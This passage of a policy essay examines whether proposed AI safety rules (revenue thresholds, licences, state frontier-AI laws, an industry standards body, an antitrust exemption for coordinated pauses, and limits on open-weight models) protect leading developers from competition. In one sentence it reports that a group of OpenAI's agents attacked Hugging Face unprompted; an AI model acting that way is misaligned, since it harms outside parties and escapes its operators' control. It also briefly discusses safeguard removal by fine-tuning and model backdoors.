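| $50 billion | $5 billion | $4.995 billion | $4.995 billion |

The smallest firm no longer pays anything, and the rule barely affects the largest either way. For the firm just below the threshold, however, another $2 million in revenue would reduce profit by $4.8 million. It would have to grow to $549 million in revenue to earn as much profit as it did at $499 million. It might delay a product, or sell itself to a developer that already complies and would have little more to pay. Where revenue can double within a year, most firms would probably pass through this range quickly, and legislators could narrow it by phasing the duties in.

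Any threshold produces this kind of oddity. LawAI, a legal research group, compares it to a speed limit, which has to be set at 65 or 66 miles an hour even though nothing changes between the two. A harder problem is that revenue measures what a company can afford, not how dangerous its model is. A start-up with thirty employees could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, and a revenue threshold would exempt it. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that start-up, but it would also impose the cost just as a challenger caught up with the leaders. Amodei favours stricter tests for frontier models than for models behind them, and says that this helps challengers, which it does while they are behind.

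### Licences

An applicant for a licence has to wait for an official's decision, and the official can refuse. In an extreme case, the Civil Aeronautics Board turned down every company that applied to become a trunk airline. AI licences could instead work like driving licences, which officials give to everyone who passes the test, however many drivers there are already. A licence is more likely to protect incumbents if its criteria are vague, if officials have no deadline or if they may consider whether the market needs another competitor.

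The best-known request for AI licences came from OpenAI, which would have needed one. In May 2023, its head, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke the licence. He added that new laws should not stop innovation by smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers, but he did not say who would set the threshold or how quickly the agency would decide on licences.

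Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues developed the idea further in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that models can acquire dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that the abilities spread fast. They thought industry self-regulation would probably not be enough. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement. Governments could empower an authority to punish violations, or require licences to deploy frontier models and possibly to develop them.

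The paper's 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so a critic could say that established developers were designing their own barrier to entry. However, much of the group worked at universities and research institutes, not every contributor endorsed every claim, and the paper named centralisation and regulatory capture as risks of its proposal. Requiring a licence for development risks centralisation because it reduces the number of organisations that may build the strongest models. Officials would also have fewer independent experts to consult, and would depend more on the companies they licensed.

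The United States has not adopted such a licence. Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary review, and state legislatures have chosen disclosure requirements. Sacks still objects to any regulatory agency for AI, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the state offices that issue driving licences. He also repeats his warning from May that such regulation would help China.

Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He accepts that chains probably find the rules easier to follow than family businesses do, but thinks the rules still leave the public better off. He also notes that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. His general point matches Peltzman's about drug and banking rules, but the restaurant comparison is weaker. A city with 3,000 restaurants can lose a hundred and remain competitive,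 but if only six companies build frontier models, keeping out one or two more significantly limits competition.

### What happened after the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives some idea of how large these effects can be. It has applied since May 2018, with few exemptions for small companies. Economists could compare markets before and after that date.

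*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 popular websites used for showing advertisements, measuring traffic and similar tasks. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent. Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

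The drop was so sudden that a fixed cost may not have been the main cause. Website owners can be liable for what their suppliers do with visitors' data, so they have reason to drop the suppliers they know least. The same could happen in AI even if no rule mentions small firms. A hospital or bank that fears liability may buy only from developers whose safety record its lawyers recognise.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found a larger effect among 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the law, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of supply and demand, they estimated that the law reduced consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting any privacy gains. Comparisons over time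 can also reflect other changes, such as Google's own efforts to remove bad apps.

Together, the two studies make it credible that a well-meant rule can drive out small firms and newcomers, at least for a while. They do not provide an estimate for AI. The GDPR applied even to a two-person app business with almost no revenue, whereas the main American laws on frontier AI exempt such businesses completely.

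### Which developers the state laws reach

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure is also less of a barrier than a licence, because a developer can publish its documents and then release its model without waiting for permission.

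California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish basic information with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing employees who warn of serious dangers. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and disclose their assessments of those risks.

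Under SB 53, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold still has to publish and report, although it is exempt from the most expensive duties. Amodei's claim in his August post that the law completely exempts companies below $500 million is therefore not quite right, but his broader point holds. Kahn notes that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, which is 130 times the $500 million threshold.

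Illinois and New York followed California closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois act mirrors both California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which legislators had overhauled earlier that year. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the three laws share their scope, definitions and core obligations. A developer can therefore do much of the compliance work once for all three states.

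| State | Law | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and reports on new models |
| New York | RAISE Act | An oversight office, alongside incident reporting |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Outside audits |

For a developer just above the revenue threshold, a $5 million audit would cost 1 per cent of revenue, which is unwelcome but unlikely to put it out of business. These laws would do little to keep small rivals out. If OpenAI and Anthropic had a selfish reason to support the Illinois bill, it was more likely that they prefer predictable rules to a different set in every state, as Developments Today suggests. They may also hope that mild laws will satisfy voters who might otherwise demand strict ones.

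As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross the 10^26 threshold. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that better data and methods can also produce a leading model with less computing, so a fixed threshold may miss a dangerous model while covering a harmless one. Governments will need to update their thresholds, as LawAI also recommends, but each update will give companies another chance to lobby, as they reportedly did over the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

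### Standards written by the leading developers

Companies can also create a barrier without legislation, by writing technical standards for things like how to test a model or what to report after an accident. A common standard is useful because it makes different developers' results comparable. But the companies that write it will tend to choose methods they already use. Customers, insurers or governments may then ask for certification, and a rival that works differently has to rebuild its procedures and pay for the certificate, or lose the business. A standard can also include requirements that a rival cannot meet at all. For example, a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor every user.

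Such a standard came closer in September 2026. On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable group could cause catastrophic damage within six to twelve months.

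His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

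The evaluators are another fixed cost, and few organisations are qualified to supply them. A new developer might have to wait for a team that is busy at OpenAI or Google. The agreement on standards and speed is a bigger concern, because competitors would decide together how fast to improve their products. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that he asked the government either to mediate or to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

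Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. On September 21 OpenAI published its own proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. In it, OpenAI recommends national and international standards that complement each other, with common measurements and incident-reporting rules, and calls for the United States to lead the effort. American leadership would presumably favour companies that already work closely with American officials, though most of the expertise is also in the United States.

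The leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were planning an organisation to write such standards. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates the talks to before Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the three companies' work on September 15. The other details come from unnamed sources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays that the companies hoped to launch it under that name by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody had explained what it could do to a company that broke the rules.

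The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA's members fund it, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and must approve most of its rules. The AI companies had reportedly wanted federal oversight too, but decided to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Their body would therefore be private like FINRA, but without a government agency supervising it. Its power to certify auditors could let three developers influence who is allowed to inspect their competitors.

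Some of the objections came from those competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI developer, wrote that the calls for safety looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme. Mills quotes his complaint that "market-dominant" companies would "define the rules and safety standards" for everyone. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Neither man is neutral, since Cohere and Meta both compete with the three companies. Zuckerberg also pitched the president an accord that same month, and went on to draft it himself.

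In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who has no competing product to sell, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he observes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not think the leading company should set the pace, even if its concern is genuine.

A slowdown that binds every developer helps the leader. If one developer is six months ahead and all of them stop for a year, it is still six months ahead afterwards, and it has sold the best model the whole time. If the agreement restrains only the most advanced models, the others catch up and the leader loses its advantage. Amodei says he wants the second version, which he expects to hurt the frontier companies and help challengers. Yet in his September essay he promises that coordination would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing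 commercial advantage". He may mean that no frontier company would fall behind another. Such an agreement would still protect their lead over everyone else unless smaller firms were really free to catch up.

### Why competitors might need to cooperate

The reply to the critics is that a company cannot reduce some dangers alone. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a developer that pauses alone loses its place to a competitor that may be less careful, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to stop. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

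Companies face a similar problem in sharing information about threats such as distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. If one company spots this and closes the accounts, the culprit can move to another company that has had no warning. Just Security argues that companies are discouraged from acting together against distillation by doubts about antitrust law, which forbids competitors to conspire against the public.

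The doubts are reasonable in the case of a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A promise not to develop or release a model looks very much like a limit on output. Felstead adds that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

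A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition over price would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a developer's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

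One design would reduce the legal risk but not remove it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and stop work on any model that fails. Other developers would then pause work on similar models until someone found a remedy. Each company could sign a separate contract with a common auditor, so competitors would make no direct promises to each other. Felstead finds this easier to defend than an open agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

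There is less evidence that antitrust law prevents companies from sharing information. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Lawfare suggests they may have limited the tests to models already released because they feared regulators. That is a guess, since a company has other good reasons not to show a competitor an unreleased product. But the government has not removed the legal doubt. In April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but also to prevent unlawful information-sharing, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

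### The proposed antitrust exemption

On July 23, 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to settle the matter. Its supporters include Google and the campaign group Encode AI, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). The alliance resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, but the resemblance doesn't count against the bill.

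The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or assistance on serious AI security risks, which include theft by hostile states, help with weapons and loss of human control. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI to reduce such risks. Before carrying out such an agreement, they would have to send the Justice Department a notice describing the risk and the restriction.

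The bill contains real safeguards. The cooperation must serve security almost exclusively, and a company that claims the exemption in court must prove that the cooperation meets this requirement. Companies that receive information must have controls to stop staff from using it for anything else. Rivals could still sue over conduct outside the exemption.

But the bill protects competitors less from agreements to delay or limit AI, which could harm them most. Schiff's office says the bill does not allow price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts or monopolisation, but the clause that rules these out refers only to the exchange of information and assistance. It would not apply to an agreement to delay or limit AI, though such an agreement would still have to pass the test of purpose. The bill also does not restrict these agreements to the companies' own models. Several cloud providers could,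 for example, put another developer out of business by agreeing not to host its model, and argue, perhaps correctly, that they were reducing a security risk.

That developer might not find out why, because the bill would keep the notices secret. Companies would not need the Justice Department to approve an agreement, nor would they have to wait for a reply. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that failed to prove their purpose. If they did prove it, damage to competition would not be enough, and the Attorney General would have to show that their agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

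A public notice could tell attackers about a weakness before anyone had repaired it. This is a strong reason to keep the technical details secret, but a weaker reason to withhold the companies' names and the length of the delay. An antitrust exemption for warnings carries little risk to customers, because companies can warn each other about a stolen model without affecting what anyone sells. An exemption for agreements on what to release is riskier, because it allows the coordination that antitrust law exists to prevent, and the public has to trust that the danger is real.

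Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, reject the industry's request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse". Felstead wants more cooperation on safety but also opposes a general exemption for AI companies. He would like the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, to issue new guidelines explaining when a court should weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically. The two agencies have already opened an inquiry into cooperation between competitors.

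Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring every frontier developer to stop when its model reaches a defined level of danger. Companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear, and legislators would decide in public what the companies would otherwise settle among themselves. In June, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law. By November, Amodei (2026) was himself proposing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Such a law could bind Anthropic as firmly as its competitors, but the effect on smaller developers would again depend on where Congress set the thresholds.

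## Who gains when open-weight models are restricted or exempted

A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot meet some safety rules, however much it spends. It can pay for an audit, but it cannot block a criminal by closing an account, because people who download the model don't need one. It also cannot limit the model to vetted security companies once others have copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) add that users can remove a published model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further. A government that fears such a model has to act before release, because nobody can recall the model afterwards.

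Open-weight models are also the main cheap competitors to the services that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. Suppose two equally good models each cost $2 per job to run. A closed developer that spent $3 billion on training and expects to sell a billion jobs must charge $5 per job to break even. A hosting company that downloaded the other model for free breaks even at $2. Actual savings vary widely. In a comparison of July 2026 prices by the investor Tunguz (2026), the median open-weight frontier model was about 15 per cent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest was about 90 per cent cheaper. A restriction can therefore both prevent criminals from getting a dangerous model and protect the leading companies from a competitor.

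American officials faced this problem in July 2026, when the Beijing developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within days. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding and cost roughly 40 per cent less. Some officials began considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models.

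### What each group of companies wants

Closed developers stand to gain from restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework, but the company did not explain how the framework would work.

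Amodei denied wanting a ban. In a statement published by Anthropic in late July, he wrote that banning American businesses from using these models would shield American AI companies from competition and do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead called for tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

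These measures could still help Anthropic. The first two would slow the Chinese developers that publish the strongest open models. The third would bind Anthropic too, but the same test is harder for an open-weight developer to pass. If a closed model is good at planning attacks, its developer can block such requests and watch for people who try to evade the block. An open-weight developer has to make the model itself less capable. This reflects a real difference in risk, so it doesn't show that the test is unfair.

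A well-funded company can also use openness against its rivals. In October 2022, Sam Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that would run on ordinary computers. He wrote in an email that such a release "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) reproduced the email, which emerged in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*.

The companies on the other side earn more when models are cheap. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the letter's signatories. They include the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, the cloud companies Amazon and CoreWeave, the model publishers Meta and Mistral, and the investor Andreessen Horowitz.

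*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) explains what some of the signatories stand to gain. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open models, whichever ones they choose. Replit, which builds its product on other companies' models, would pay less for them, and its president welcomed "some price pressure". Forlini thinks OpenAI may have signed because it fears officials deciding which models a company can offer. Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* suggests that OpenAI gave up little by signing if it was privately pursuing the opposite aim. Foundation Capital is a venture capital firm with its own interests, and it concedes that "everyone in this fight is self-interested".

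Some supporters of open models also want public money. The letter asks the government to expand start-ups' access to computing power and to invest in shared training data. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House before joining OpenAI, says that people lobbied him while he was there for a federally funded data centre, costing at least $10 billion, where start-ups could train models at subsidised rates and then give them away. Unlike the industries Stigler described, chip makers and cloud companies have no reason to fear that subsidies will attract newcomers, because the newcomers would buy their chips and computing power.

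Moonshot had a practical reason to publish K3's weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away. Moonshot kept a claim on the income through its licence, which requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement if their annual revenue exceeds $20 million (Willison, 2026).

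The companies' interests also depend on which policy is under discussion. The table sets out the likely effects of three.

| Group | Ban on Chinese open models | Limits on publishing any powerful model | Exemption of American open models from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed American developers | Gain, because they lose cheap rivals | Gain for the same reason | Lose, because only they face delays |
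| American developers that publish weights | Gain, because customers need a replacement | Lose their product or have to close it | Gain a faster release |
| Chip makers and cloud companies | Lose some business, unless customers switch to other models | Lose customers that run their own models | Gain |
| Companies that build on others' models | Lose a cheap supplier | Lose several | Gain choice |

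American developers of open models would do best if the government discouraged Chinese models and exempted American ones. Officials came close to doing both that summer.

### The argument between Sacks and Ball

In a July 17 post about K3, Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, guessed that the administration would eventually see its "best strategy" in creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" for companies that use Chinese open-weight models. It would not need a ban, because it could "direct every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD" (nonbinding guidance that spreads fear, uncertainty and doubt). He imagined the Federal Reserve reporting in a bulletin that Chinese models might contain backdoors, hidden weaknesses that let an outsider in. "It needn't be that well justified," he wrote, because regulated businesses would back off anyway.

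A regulator's warning about Chinese models would probably lead banks to drop them, even if nobody has found a backdoor. A bank saves some money by using such a model, but if something goes wrong, it will have to explain why it ignored the warning, so dropping the model is safer. Website owners behaved similarly after the GDPR, when they dropped the suppliers they knew least. The model's developer also has little to challenge in court, since a warning forbids nothing.

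Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture" in a statement to Axios on K3 that appeared the same day. He also attacked Ball's post. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*, which quotes much of the exchange, Sacks claimed that such a policy would lock in a duopoly. Mowshowitz, who sympathises with Ball, calls this a misreading.

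Ball answered that under the current administration, five federal departments, NASA and Congress had already barred their staff from Chinese AI because of dangers that he thought they had not properly demonstrated. In his view, regulated companies had already taken the hint. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, replied that Congress had restricted only the models of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and had allowed waivers. His reply answers Ball's point about Congress but not his point about the departments.

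Ball insisted that he was predicting, not recommending, and said that his writing tries to "describe reality as I see it". In a later post he described governments' falling tolerance for powerful open models and added, "You don't have to *like* this. I don't." The passage about soft law mostly supports him, since it begins with "I would guess" and ends with an assumption about what officials will do. But he also called the tactic the officials' best strategy and advised against frightening the large cloud companies, because that would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers". Even Mowshowitz reads the post as partly a hint about how to carry out the tactic.

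The post is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted such warnings, although OpenAI would have profited from them. It is better evidence of how easily an administration could protect the company. Axios' sources, quoted by Mowshowitz, said the White House had already considered making American hosts of Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches. Officials who wanted lighter regulation stopped that plan, but another source described a push to publicise possible backdoors. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the administration publicly defended open models while accusing Moonshot of distilling American ones.

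Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) compares vague warnings with a complaint about dumping, the sale of foreign goods at unfairly low prices. An agency can spread doubt without producing the evidence of underpricing and injury required of a company that alleges dumping. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* says officials should judge real security concerns on their merits, and calls manufactured uncertainty "incumbent protectionism".

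### How much danger a released model adds

The usual way to judge those merits is the marginal-risk test, which compares the harm people could do with a newly released model to the harm they could already do with other models, ordinary hacking tools and search engines. Suppose criminals would break into 1,000 companies next year without the release and 1,050 with it. The marginal risk is 50 break-ins. If defenders use the same model to prevent 30 of those, the net increase is 20.

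The US government applied this test in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on open weights and received responses from OpenAI (2024) and others. In its report, the agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks. That finding is now out of date because it concerned models far weaker than Mythos, but the method remains useful.

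The test can mislead in two ways. First, each release raises the baseline for the next, so ten models that each add 50 break-ins add 500 in total, even though each increase looked minor when compared with the previous model. Second, closed models are a poor baseline. Their developers block some requests and close some accounts, so an open model with the same abilities gives attackers more than they had before.

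How much an open model adds therefore depends partly on how far it trails the closed ones. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz reports UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks before K3, down from six to ten months a year earlier. He put K3 itself at least four months behind and probably six, and an unofficial score on an index from the research group Epoch AI also suggested six. The gap may be wider for long, autonomous attacks, since open models do best on short and relatively easy coding tasks.

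The gap between closed and open-weight models limits what access restrictions on closed models can achieve. If open-weight models are six months behind, attackers can get in October what only vetted companies could use in April, so defenders have six months to repair their systems. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, who expected a Chinese model to match Mythos by the end of the year, and an American think tank, which expected a match in February 2027.

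Even people who worry about open models thought K3 added fairly little danger. Ball thought such models made the world "a bit more dangerous", though not yet enough for people to notice. Mowshowitz estimated a 10 per cent chance that people would regret the release and about a 2 per cent chance that it was a serious mistake. These are personal judgements, but neither would support an emergency ban on K3.

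The open letter's signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that attackers would benefit more than defenders. His example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The signatories have a better case in cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can sometimes repair it the same day. The balance depends on the type of attack, so neither argument settles the question for open weights as a whole.

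A ban on American companies using Chinese models would do little about misuse in either field, since criminals could still download them. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) concludes that some American measures may help OpenAI and Anthropic but do "precious little" to govern what AI can do. Like Stigler's oil quota, the ban would protect domestic companies far better than it would serve its stated purpose. It would make more sense as a precaution against backdoors, which endanger the company that runs the model. But the government could then limit the ban to critical infrastructure, an option Mowshowitz thinks worth considering.

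Developers can also try to reduce the danger before release. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz saw no explicit safeguards against misuse in K3, and thought it would be foolish to rely on any in a model whose weights were about to be published. Developers could instead leave cyberattack material out of the training data, but this may have a limited effect because hacking and ordinary programming use largely the same skills. Some testers still found K3 oddly weak at hacking, possibly because Moonshot trained it largely on the answers of an Anthropic model that refuses hacking tasks.

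Leaving material out of training has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because removing a safeguard does not restore the missing knowledge. A determined user could still add it through fine-tuning. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that may make open-weight models safer, but he wants testing to show whether the risk can be reduced.

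### The exemption reported in August

On August 4, White House officials discussed their framework for the voluntary review of new models with leading AI companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026, The Wall Street Journal) reported that the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and would exempt open models from American companies, including Nvidia. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributed the exemption to three unnamed people. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so outsiders could not check the wording.

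Risk can explain part of this. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American ones, so a review aimed at the most dangerous models would have passed over them anyway. But a separate exemption was then unnecessary, because a capability threshold would already have let weak open models through. The exemption makes a difference only once an open model reaches the threshold, which is when testing before release matters most, because the developer cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

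Industry interest is a plausible explanation for the rest. Some of the country's largest companies backed the open letter, which had appeared eleven days before the meeting. But *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July, and the exemption helps their competitors. Small open-source developers had little chance to ask for it, since *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left them out. If companies won the exemption, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta are more likely to have done so, but no report traces it to them.

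Officials may also have been thinking of China. They could ask Nvidia to delay a model for 30 days but could not make Moonshot wait, and it had not submitted its K3 model for review. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies choose Chinese open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. DoorDash, for example, plans to use them for routine analysis while keeping sensitive work with an American provider. Delaying American open models might send more such customers to Chinese developers. That concern is a public reason for the exemption that also benefits Nvidia, much as the Baptists' reasons benefited the bootleggers.

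The framework's wording would help decide between these explanations. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that exempt models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply. If the framework provides for that, the exemption mostly restates the threshold, and risk explains it well enough. If it exempts open models however capable they become, industry interest or competition with China explains it better.

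### What each side would need to show

Anyone who wants to restrict an open-weight model should have to show, in tests run with its safeguards removed, that it gives attackers something they cannot already get. They should also have to show that attackers would gain more from it than defenders would, and that the restriction would affect the attackers. The last point is especially hard to show for a model that a foreign company has already published. An agency that warns of backdoors should be able to give evidence of one, or at least explain why the model is riskier than the alternatives.

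Supporters of an exemption cannot rely indefinitely on open models lagging behind closed ones. They would need to name the level of ability at which the exemption ends and accept testing before release for models that reach it. If they argue that open models help defenders more than attackers, they should show that companies use them to repair flaws faster than criminals use them to find new ones. They would also need to show that a model's built-in safeguards survive fine-tuning. A well-equipped laboratory could test this by retraining the model on attack material and measuring how much it costs to restore the missing abilities.

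## Who chooses the first users of a new model

A developer that keeps a new model's weights secret can let some customers use the model weeks before the rest, whereas publishing the weights gives everyone the model on the same day. American developers chose the early customers themselves until June 2026. Federal officials have since taken part in the choice, under a framework that the White House refuses to publish.

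### What early access is worth

An organisation with early access can find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers have the same tool. Suppose a new model can find 400 serious flaws in a bank's software and the bank's engineers can repair 20 a day, so the repairs take 20 days. If the bank gets the model 30 days before the general release, it finishes ten days before the release. If it gets the model on release day, criminals have almost three weeks to find a flaw that the engineers haven't yet repaired.

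Some security fixes protect far more people than others. When the maker of a widely used operating system fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. A bank that fixes its own payment system mainly protects its own customers, and attackers may move on to a bank without early access. Giving early access to only a few very large software companies can therefore be good for security, even though it favours companies that are already large.

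Early access is also worth money. A security company can build a product on the new model and sign contracts while its competitors are still using the old one. This advantage returns with every release. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group filed in a lawsuit over the White House framework, notes that developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. If a developer released four models a year and gave its partners each one 30 days early, the partners would have a better model than their competitors for 120 days, about a third of the year. A security company that expected an extra $10 million in profit from early access would be willing to spend almost that much on lawyers, lobbyists and donations to become a partner.

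Still, the list has to be short, because each organisation on it gives criminals another place to steal access from. If each partner had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking access before the general release, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with 20 partners and 63 per cent with 200. Whoever draws up the list therefore has to turn away organisations that could make good use of the model.

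### The developers' own lists

Anthropic gave Mythos, its model for finding and exploiting software flaws, to a handful of partners through Project Glasswing. OpenAI set up a similar group, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. The two companies themselves chose which businesses and agencies to admit, and they "often included major enterprise customers", according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

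A developer has good reasons to admit a large customer. The customer may run systems that millions of people depend on, and the developer already knows its staff and can watch how they use the model. But the customer may also spend millions of dollars a year with the developer, and the developer will want to keep it happy. A chain of small hospitals might need the help more but bring in much less money.

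Investors create the same conflict of interest. Amazon, for example, is Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer and runs servers for a large part of the internet. Anthropic would have both a strong security reason and a financial reason to give Amazon a new model early, and an outsider who saw Amazon on a list of first users could not tell which reason had mattered. Likewise, CNBC's remark about enterprise customers shows that the developers had a conflict of interest, but not that it changed who got early access.

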